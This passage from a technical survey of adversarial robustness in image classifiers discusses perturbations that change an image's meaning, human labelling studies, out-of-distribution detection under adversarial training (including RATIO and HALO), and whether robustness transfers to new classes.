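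Jacobsen and colleagues alter a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. An almost invisible perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry takes a change of only 23.2. A classifier that is robust with radius 24 must still label the strawberry image "tennis ball", yet it may change its label for the almost invisible perturbation. Giving each example its own radius doesn't solve this, because the same image needs a smaller radius in one direction than in another. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the strawberry image is ambiguous because it contains two objects.

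*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes a more general argument from line drawings. It overlays a thin drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random noise, and a parachute becomes visible in both. The paper's bounds imply that a meaningful change to an $n$ by $n$ image can fit into a number of pixels proportional to $n$, out of $n^2$ in total. A classifier that matches human vision should therefore respond to some small perturbations.

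Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the conflict between robustness and human judgement by calling a perturbation adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged. Under this definition, a robust classifier doesn't have to ignore perturbations that change the true label, but training one requires knowing which perturbations do.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons why networks can be robust within large balls that contain images with other meanings and still do well on test data. MNIST's digits are centred and tidied, so the dataset lacks images that fall between classes. It also has overly robust features, which predict the label well and resist large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even under changes of 0.4, although people can draw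 an 8 with thick or thin strokes.

They formalise this with a hidden class $z$ that is $-1$ or $1$. The feature $x_1 = z/2$ determines the human label. Another feature, $x_2$, equals $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}$$

and $-z$ otherwise. Among all the inputs that people could label, $k$ is large. At $k=100$, $x_2$ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual inputs and brings $k$ close to 1. At $k=1.01$, the match rises to 99.5%.

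A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is almost perfect on the dataset, and no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.99 can change its prediction. But changing $x_1$ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the human label without changing this classifier's prediction. A classifier that uses $x_1$ would label the changed input correctly, but it would fail a robustness test with radius 0.99. Training at that radius therefore favours $x_2$, the wrong feature.

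In this model, the problem could also spread to inputs far from the data. On the wider range of inputs, where $k=100$, the classifier based on $x_2$ would be little better than chance even without an attack. This only illustrates how image networks could fail, and whether they generally fail in this way is an empirical question.

One suggested remedy is to vary the misleading features during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits before perturbing them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered images, but at large radii they still did worse than a network with standard training.

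### Training against changes of meaning

Another remedy is to train on the altered images with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, asked ten people to label 500 altered MNIST digits and added these to adversarial training. They tested the networks on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand:

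| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people on edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image recovered more than half of the lost agreement but lowered accuracy under attack by about ten points. It is the best of these options if between 43% and 90% of attacks change the meaning. Training on the algorithm's own labels was much worse, and agreement fell to 28% for the adversarially trained network. Rauter and colleagues describe these labels as those of the starting images, so training on them would reward the network for ignoring the change. The exact trade-off is uncertain because the experiment used one small network, and the tests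 under attack and on edited digits had only 100 images each.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels for colour images. They doubled the usual CIFAR-10 radius to 16/255. At that size, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the classifier to answer "frog". Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

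For perturbations above 12/255, their method alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, it penalizes attacks for changing the image's appearance, as measured by a learned metric of visual similarity, and requires the network to keep its original prediction. In the other, it allows the appearance to change and trains the network towards a blend of its predictions for the clean image and for a more strongly altered one. The method improved accuracy under attack at both 8/255 and 16/255. But it uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgements, so it is limited by how well the two agree.

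### Evidence from natural images

Some perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 change what people see in an image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked test images that a highly robust network had mislabelled. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images, and 727 were judged invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, or about 2.8% of the full test set, most of the human labellers gave the same new label as the network.

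On those images the network broke the robustness requirement but agreed with people, so it was not excessively invariant. The benchmark still counted its answer as an error. A classifier that met the requirement would have been wrong by human judgement. Because the attack searched for changes that fooled the network rather than people, this count may understate how many norm balls contain images that people would label differently from the original. However, the labellers were few and belonged to the research team.

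*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar but informal test. A lecture audience saw a house altered towards a road and a sea altered towards a mountain, both by attacks at 8/255, and agreed with the network's new labels when choosing from a short list. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected perturbations of this size more than 80% of the time. This contradicts the common assumption that such changes are invisible, although noticing a perturbation doesn't mean seeing a different object.

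On larger photographs, the usual norm balls look too small instead. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ImageNet networks to design perturbations, then showed people the perturbed images for a fifth of a second, with nine possible answers. Perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 30, designed with a network trained to be robust within radius 3, changed about 90% of human answers. Random perturbations of that size and those designed with a standard network hardly affected people's answers. For scale, typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in $\ell_2$ distance.

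A radius of 30 would therefore be too large in the directions found using the robust network, although people tolerate random changes of that size. The training radius of 3 is too small. A comparable robust network was still too sensitive in those directions, since people needed perturbations about twice as large before their answers changed as often as the network's.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct human evidence about distant inputs. Its search uses an image generator to produce pictures as far as possible from a starting photograph while keeping the network's score for the original class high. In pixel space, the generated pictures were about 280 away from the starting photographs, both for a standard ResNet-50 and for one trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, compared with about 142 between photographs of the same class.

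Twenty-five people then chose among 12 classes for each picture. They recognised the original class significantly more often in the robust network's pictures than in the standard network's. Other robust networks classified 94% of the robust network's pictures as the original class, compared with 22% of the standard network's. People therefore agreed with the robust network's constant prediction more often than with the standard network's at more than 90 training radii from the starting image, which is the reverse of the MNIST result.

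The robust network's advantage shrank when the search maximised distance in the network's deeper features instead of in pixels. Its pictures became harder for people to recognise, while the standard network's became easier. Adversarial training seems to have done more to improve which changes in brightness and contrast the network ignores than which changes in an object's form it ignores.

The search by Tausani and colleagues doesn't steer towards another class, so it can miss the high-confidence paths that lead from a goose to something that looks like a dog. Because people had to choose among 12 classes, their answers also can't distinguish a picture of a different object from one that shows nothing recognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave the prediction unchanged, calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations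 carries over to such changes. A more direct test would steer the search towards other classes, stop at equal distances for robust and standard networks, and let people answer "none of these".

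## Whether robust classifiers can tell that an input belongs to no known class

To reject photographs of unseen classes, a system has to pair its classifier with a detector that rejects low-scoring inputs. In most experiments, norm-ball training makes unaltered photographs of unseen classes harder to detect, but it also makes the detector harder to manipulate.

### Scores and how to judge them

Suppose a detector treats an image as belonging to a known class if the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its top label, is at least 0.80. If four images from known classes score 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four from unseen classes score 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40, the detector accepts three of the known images and one of the unseen ones.

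The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. It depends on the threshold, so researchers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of the known images. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half:

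$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{known}}) > s(X_{\text{new}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(X_{\text{known}}) = s(X_{\text{new}})\big).$$

In the example, the known image has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would average 50%, and a value below 50% means unfamiliar images usually score higher than known ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lower confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee better detection. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on other image collections and on noise. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 lowered average confidence on the unfamiliar images from 62.0% to 55.8%. But AUROC fell from 94.2% to 88.9%, because the scores of known and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

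### Detecting unaltered images

A larger drop appears in Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 8/255 and combined it with four detectors:

- ODIN uses the maximum softmax probability, but first rescales the class scores and slightly perturbs the input to raise the network's confidence.
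- The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's features for each known class, and rejects inputs whose features are far from all of them.
- Outlier Exposure adds images from outside the known classes to training and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels on them.
- Network Agnostophobia also trains on such outliers, using a slightly different loss.

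The table gives false-positive rates for unaltered images, first with standard training and then with adversarial training:

| Detector | ImageNet photographs | Internet photographs | MNIST digits | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% → 72.8% | 30.3% → 70.9% | 28.2% → 77.9% | 12.1% → 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% → 46.0% | 76.5% → 73.1% | 8.9% → 9.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% → 68.6% | 24.6% → 57.6% | 18.5% → 71.9% | 0% → 99.9% |
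| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% → 58.6% | 14.0% → 52.9% | 15.6% → 55.2% | 0% → 0% |

Song and colleagues used six image sets in all, which gives 24 comparisons. Adversarial training raised the false-positive rate in 19 of them, left it at zero in four and lowered it slightly in one.

To look for a cause, Song and colleagues plotted the features from the network's last convolutional layer in two dimensions. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the unfamiliar ones after standard training but overlapped considerably with them after adversarial training. Such plots can distort distances, but the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in the features themselves, also did worse with adversarial training. Its false-positive rate on ImageNet photographs rose about sixfold. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of the differences between known and unfamiliar images before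 the network calculates any class probabilities.

Non-robust networks can also fail on noise. When Song and colleagues used Outlier Exposure with a different architecture and no adversarial training, the detector accepted 85.7% of the uniform noise images.

### The effect of the training radius

Training with smaller balls harms detection much less. In experiments by Augustin and colleagues, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 reduced AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 94.2% to 92.7%. On the SVHN house numbers, AUROC was 96.9% with standard training and 97.0% at radius 0.25, but 91.0% at radius 0.5.

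The rest of the training procedure also matters. Augustin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average AUROC of 88.9%, while another group's network, trained with the same radius of 0.5, had 81.8%. Augustin and colleagues attribute their better result to stronger data augmentation. Nearly all of the difference comes from uniform noise, on which their network scored 83.2% and the other scored 46.1%. On the remaining five sets, their network averaged 90.1% and the other averaged 88.9%.

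Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ImageNet models with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. They combined each model with 21 detectors and tested it on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Average detection performance fell as the training radius grew:

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
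| $\ell_2$ radius 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% | 48.1% |
| $\ell_2$ radius 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| $\ell_2$ radius 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

Accuracy falls along with AUROC, which suggests a simple explanation. Detectors often give low scores to known images that the classifier mislabels, and robust classifiers mislabel more of them. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, then

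$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs calculated with only the correctly labelled or only the mislabelled known images. Across all the detectors, Krumpl and colleagues found a gap of roughly 10 points between the two. Going from no robust training to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 costs 21 points of accuracy, which would lower AUROC by only about 2 points if both terms stayed the same. The actual loss is 18 points, so most of it must come from changes in the scores themselves.

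Mislabelled images matter more for the maximum softmax probability, whose average AUROC was 90.7% against correctly labelled images and 67.7% against mislabelled ones. By the same calculation, the lower accuracy would reduce this detector's AUROC by about 5 points. Krumpl and colleagues found that this detector's performance rose steeply with model accuracy among models no more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, most of them adversarially trained. Performance rose more modestly for detectors that measure distances in feature space. Much of the harm therefore depends on which detector is added to the robust classifier.

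Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* that a detector should reject an image from a known class if the classifier mislabels it, because the system would otherwise return a wrong answer. This choice can change which detector performs better. On a ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability had a false-positive rate 27.5% higher than that of a gradient-based detector when the detectors were expected to accept every validation image, but 16.6% lower when they were expected to accept only correctly labelled ones.

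By this standard, a detector should also accept a foggy cat if the classifier still answers "cat", and reject it otherwise. Zhu and colleagues therefore test whether the system can trust its label, while the usual measures are of whether it can tell that an image comes from a known class. A robust classifier that has low confidence when it is wrong does better by their standard than in the table above, but the usual measures test more directly for unseen classes.

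### When someone perturbs the image

An attacker can perturb an unfamiliar image so that the detector accepts it, or a known image so that the detector rejects it. When the detector's score is based on class probabilities, the attack resembles the one used in adversarial training, but it follows the gradient to concentrate the probabilities on one label or spread them more evenly.

Without robust training, these attacks nearly always succeed. Song and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 and also tried to make the classifier return a label of their choice. With the ODIN detector and a standard network, they succeeded on every ImageNet photograph. With an adversarially trained network, ODIN accepted 49.2% of the perturbed photographs, and the system returned the chosen label for 20.0%.

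The 49.2% understates the detector's weakness, since the detector accepted 72.8% of unperturbed photographs of the same kind. The attack had to balance getting images accepted against getting them classified with the chosen label, so the lower figure doesn't mean that perturbed images are easier to detect.

Tests that attack only the detector show the benefit of robust training more clearly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Augustin and colleagues, perturbing unfamiliar images within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 reduced the AUROC of a standard network from 94.2% to 1.6%. The same perturbations reduced the AUROC of a network adversarially trained at radius 0.5 from 88.9% to 57.4%.

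Adversarial training therefore also makes the network's confidence change more slowly around photographs of unfamiliar objects, but that confidence can still be high. If a network is 80% confident that a photograph of a chair shows a cat, keeping its confidence steady doesn't correct the mistake.

### Two squares of known data and two of outliers

A two-dimensional example shows why constant predictions around known examples don't ensure robust detection. It comes from Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*. The known classes and the outliers fill four squares, each three units wide:

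| Data | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| Outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
| Outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.5. The areas the attacker can reach from the two known classes touch along part of the horizontal axis, so a robust classifier has to change its label there. Gaps separate both areas from the points the attacker can reach from the outliers. Perfect classification and perfect detection are therefore both possible under attack.

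Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained four small networks on 1,000 points from each of two classes and 1,000 outliers. All four learned to label the known points correctly and to give both labels equal probability on the outliers. The first had no other requirement. The second also had to keep its output constant in balls around the known points, the third in balls around the outliers, and the fourth in both. The detector accepted an input as belonging to a known class if the maximum softmax probability exceeded 0.9.

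Consider a horizontal line at height 4.25, which crosses the upper-left outliers between −7 and −4 and class 0 between 0 and 3. Moving right along it, the detector has to switch from rejecting to accepting somewhere between −4 and 0. If a network fully meets its training requirements, they restrict the switch as follows:

| Balls included in training | Where the switch can lie |
|---|---|
| None | −4 to 0 |
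| Around known points | −4 to −1.5 |
| Around outliers | −2.5 to 0 |
| Around both | −2.5 to −1.5 |

An attacker can move a known point left to −1.5 or an outlier right to −2.5. The classifier withstands both attacks only if it switches from rejecting to accepting inputs between these two positions, and only the fourth set of requirements guarantees that it does. Requiring robustness in balls around the known points ensures that the classifier accepts inputs in those balls, but doesn't limit how far beyond them it accepts inputs.

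The trained networks behaved accordingly. The first made no errors on unaltered points but was vulnerable to both attacks. The second labelled everything within reach of the known classes correctly, but its detector accepted some points within reach of the outliers. The third rejected everything within reach of the outliers but got some points within reach of the known classes wrong. The fourth withstood both attacks.

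All four networks were trained on outliers, so the example doesn't test an ordinary robust classifier. Without outliers, no term in the loss would cause the switch, and class 0's acceptance region could extend left without limit. Even the fourth network's training doesn't constrain its output at a point such as (9, 9), far from all four squares.

### Constraining balls around outliers

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), along with their proof of overconfidence far from the data. ACET trains normally on known images and searches a ball around each outlier for the point where the network's output is farthest from uniform. RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, adds adversarial training on the known images:

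$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i} L(\theta,z,y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o} L(\theta,z,u)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is the source of outliers, and $u$ is a target that gives every class the same probability. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.25 or 0.5 around known images and 1 around outliers. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web. For testing, Augustin and colleagues used six other image sets:

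| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, unfamiliar images perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
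| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

At the same radius, RATIO detects unfamiliar images better than adversarial training alone, particularly under attack, and is also more accurate on perturbed images from the known classes. RATIO trains on millions of additional images, but this advantage can't explain the whole gain, because Outlier Exposure also uses such images, without training for robustness within norm balls, and its AUROC drops to 8.7% under attack.

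ACET constrains predictions in balls around outliers but not around known images, yet it labels 52.3% of known images correctly under attack. So constraints around either kind of image also affect predictions near the other. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the training teaches the network to ignore spurious features everywhere. Their ACET figures come from a smaller network because ACET was unstable on the larger one.

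### Outliers unlike those used in training

The value of training on outliers depends on how well it carries over to other unfamiliar images, since nobody can collect examples of every possible object. RATIO's average gain hides large differences between test sets. For CIFAR-10 networks, these are the AUROCs on three of the six:

| Unfamiliar images | Standard, unaltered | RATIO 0.25, unaltered | Adversarial 0.5, perturbed | RATIO 0.25, perturbed |
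|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Classrooms | 95.6% | 98.3% | 52.8% | 89.1% |
| Uniform noise | 95.0% | 99.9% | 62.0% | 99.8% |

RATIO improves robustness on all three, but it doesn't improve the detection of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. These are difficult to detect because many CIFAR-100 classes resemble CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, for example, look much like CIFAR-10's trucks. A mismatch between the training outliers and CIFAR-100 doesn't explain the result, because the outliers and both CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

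The problem is worse when the known classes come from CIFAR-100. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was 81.1% with standard training, 76.0% with adversarial training at radius 0.25 and 73.2% with RATIO at the same radius. RATIO's average across all six sets was higher because of its results on classrooms, smoothed noise and uniform noise.

Results on higher-resolution photographs give some evidence that the choice of outliers matters too. Augustin and colleagues trained networks on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes and used the remaining classes as outliers. RATIO raised AUROC from 89.6% to 99.1% on aircraft and from 91.6% to 98.7% on food, but only from 90.6% to 92.8% on flowers. ImageNet has several classes of aircraft and food but very few of flowers, which may explain the smaller gain on flowers. Adversarial training alone lowered AUROC on all three.

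HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, trains on outliers with a loss modelled on TRADES:

$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,u\big) + \beta\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

For outliers, the first term of HALO's loss trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on the unaltered image, and the second penalizes changes in its output on nearby images. For known images, HALO combines the TRADES loss with the deliberately mislabelled examples that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced to reduce excess margin.

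They compared HALO with other methods on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255. ALOE uses RATIO's loss with $\ell_\infty$ balls. OSAD, an open-set adversarial defence, tries to remove the effect of perturbations from the network's features and adds an output layer designed to reject unknown classes. ATD trains a separate detector on a robust network's features. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, the AUROCs were:

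| Method | Unaltered | Unfamiliar images perturbed | Known images perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, no outliers | 72.0% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 35.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 62.2% | 57.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

ALOE's results show that training on norm balls around outliers doesn't always help. ALOE detects unaltered outlier images slightly better than TRADES but is less robust to all three attacks. RATIO, which trains with nearly the same loss, did much better in its own tests, but those used smaller perturbations and a broader collection of outliers.

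HALO also worked well on some images very unlike its training outliers, which were photographs from ImageNet classes. Without perturbations, its AUROC was 94.6% on house numbers and 96.1% on textures. It was lowest on CIFAR-100, at 83.4%, which again suggests that resemblance to the known classes makes detection harder than difference from the training outliers does. TRADES, however, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 (71.7%) than on handwritten digits (51.6%), although the digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

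With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, none of the methods exceeded 50% when the attacker perturbed both kinds of image.

### Why the nearest label can be easier to learn

Robust networks match the nearest training label more often than standard ones, yet they usually detect unfamiliar images less well. A theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that these two tasks can require very different amounts of data. Its simplest case has two classes on a line and a small number $\epsilon$, the share of the data that comes from rare regions:

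| Inputs | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Known, share $1-\epsilon$ | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 |
| Known, share $\epsilon$ | 3 to 4 | −4 to −3 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 to 6 | −6 to −5 |

Both classes are equally common. Unfamiliar inputs on the right are nearest to a positive known input, and those on the left are nearest to a negative one. A classifier can learn this from one positive and one negative example by putting the boundary halfway between them. The boundary then lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so every unfamiliar input gets the label of its nearest known input. Eight examples include both classes more than 99% of the time, however small $\epsilon$ is.

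To detect unfamiliar inputs, a learner must distinguish the rare inputs between 3 and 4 from the unfamiliar ones between 5 and 6. A learner that has seen no rare examples has no basis for accepting the first group and rejecting the second. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, ten examples contain no rare input 99% of the time, since $0.999^{10}\approx 0.99$. The learner needs about 10,600 examples to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one from each rare interval.

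The general theorem holds for any number of classes $C\ge 2$, any number of dimensions and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. For each choice of these values, there are distributions for which learning the nearest labels takes at most on the order of $C\log C$ examples, while detection takes at least on the order of $C/\epsilon$.

The proof replaces the intervals with small cubes and gives each class one common, one rare and one unfamiliar cube. The cubes of different classes are far enough apart that every unfamiliar input is closest to its own class. Learning the nearest labels then requires one example from each common cube. With 100 classes, collecting these takes about 520 random examples on average. Getting an example from one particular rare cube takes an average of $C/\epsilon$ random examples, or 100,000 when $\epsilon$ is 0.001.

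According to Yang and colleagues, if unfamiliar inputs can be detected, they can also be classified robustly, because each detected input can be given the label of its nearest neighbour.

The theorem doesn't explain the benchmark results on real images, because it requires a detector to recognise even the rare known inputs, whereas the benchmarks allow it to reject 5% of known images. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.001$, a detector that accepts only inputs between −2 and 2 accepts 99.9% of known inputs and no unfamiliar ones. A learner could find a similar rule from a few examples by accepting only inputs close to them, so the theorem doesn't imply that a low false-positive rate requires a large sample.

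The distributions are also artificial because every unfamiliar input has a clear nearest class. An unseen photograph can be almost equally close to several classes. The theorem shows that a suitable learner can find the nearest labels, but robust CIFAR-10 networks mostly don't return them.

A network can give every unfamiliar input the nearest label and still be bad at detection. Suppose a network on this line gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its boundary is at 0, so it returns the nearest label for every unfamiliar input, and its NCG accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is 82% at 1.5 and 99.6% at 5.5. Every unfamiliar input gets a higher maximum softmax probability than every known one, so the AUROC of that score is 0%.

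## Whether robustness carries over when new classes are given names or examples

Experimenters can give an unseen class, such as trucks, its own label after robust training. The new decision boundaries then come from examples of trucks or from the word "truck", so the experiment tests the network's features rather than its old boundaries. It can measure how accurately the system labels unaltered images of the new classes or how often those labels withstand attack, and the two results often differ.

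### Accuracy on new classes

There are two common ways to reuse a trained network. Fixed-feature transfer removes the last layer and trains a linear classifier on the remaining network's features. Full-network transfer starts from the trained weights and updates all of them on the new dataset.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tried both on 12 datasets. They compared ImageNet networks with standard training and networks trained within $\ell_2$ balls. These are the accuracies on unaltered images for some of the datasets, with averages over all 12:

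| New dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
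| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust networks did at least as well as standard ones on every dataset, but more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. When the full network was updated, the average gain was less than one point.

Both kinds of network learned from the same ImageNet images, so the gain must come from the ball constraint. The comparison slightly favours the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues chose the best radius for each new dataset and standard networks have no radius to choose. They used separate training runs to choose the radius and to measure accuracy, so the gain can't come from lucky runs, but some of it could come from the extra choice.

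The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest the best radius depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount $\delta$, a network that is insensitive to all changes up to a radius larger than $\delta$ can't distinguish them. CIFAR images have to be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across, which turns each pixel into a block of about 49 and makes $\ell_2$ differences about seven times as large. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, the datasets behaved much more alike.

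Accuracy on the old classes predicted these results poorly. With one architecture, training at radius 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%. However, ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, frogs and trucks, so the classifier had already seen several of CIFAR-10's classes under other labels.

### Robustness on new classes

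For a linear classifier on fixed features, robustness depends on how far an attack can move the features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an image and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the weights for two new classes. If no perturbation within the ball moves the features by more than $\rho$, the difference between the two scores changes by at most $\|w_a-w_b\|\rho$. With no constant terms in the scores, label $a$ therefore withstands every attack if, for every other class $b$,

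$$\langle w_a-w_b,\phi(x)\rangle > \|w_a-w_b\|\,\rho.$$

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the robustness of a network's features can limit how much an attack harms a linear classifier on a new task, regardless of how the network was pretrained.

However, adversarial training requires only that the old labels stay the same under attack, and doesn't directly require $\rho$ to be small. Suppose a network computes two features and its old classifier uses only the first. Training can leave the second feature vulnerable to attack, and a new class that depends on that feature will then gain no robustness from the training.

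*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies when robustness carries over to new tasks, using a data model where each input combines a few underlying features. If adversarial pretraining makes each hidden unit respond to only one underlying feature, a classifier built on the network and trained on clean data for a new task is also robust. Some networks that minimize the ordinary pretraining loss lack this property, and classifiers built on them are not robust.

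In few-shot learning, a classifier has only a handful of examples of each new class. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) trains a network adversarially on classes with many examples, then averages its features over the few clean examples of each new class. After a calibration step, it assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. This method was more robust than earlier ones, although it does no adversarial training on the new classes.

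Most of those earlier methods used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small artificial tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) had found that their meta-learning method was far more robust than transfer from a robust network. The conflicting results suggest that robustness depends heavily on how the new classifier uses the features.

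Fine-tuning a whole network can destroy the robustness it started with. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that networks made robust on ImageNet did not stay robust on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adversarial robustness first rose along with accuracy during fine-tuning, then declined. Updating intermediate layers, such as attention layers, balanced accuracy and robustness better than updating everything or only the last layer. Full-network transfer gave the highest accuracy in the experiments of Salman and colleagues, but robustness may not survive it.

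Fine-tuning can also include adversarial attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared ways of doing this on six datasets and found that starting from a robust network was clearly best when computing resources were limited.

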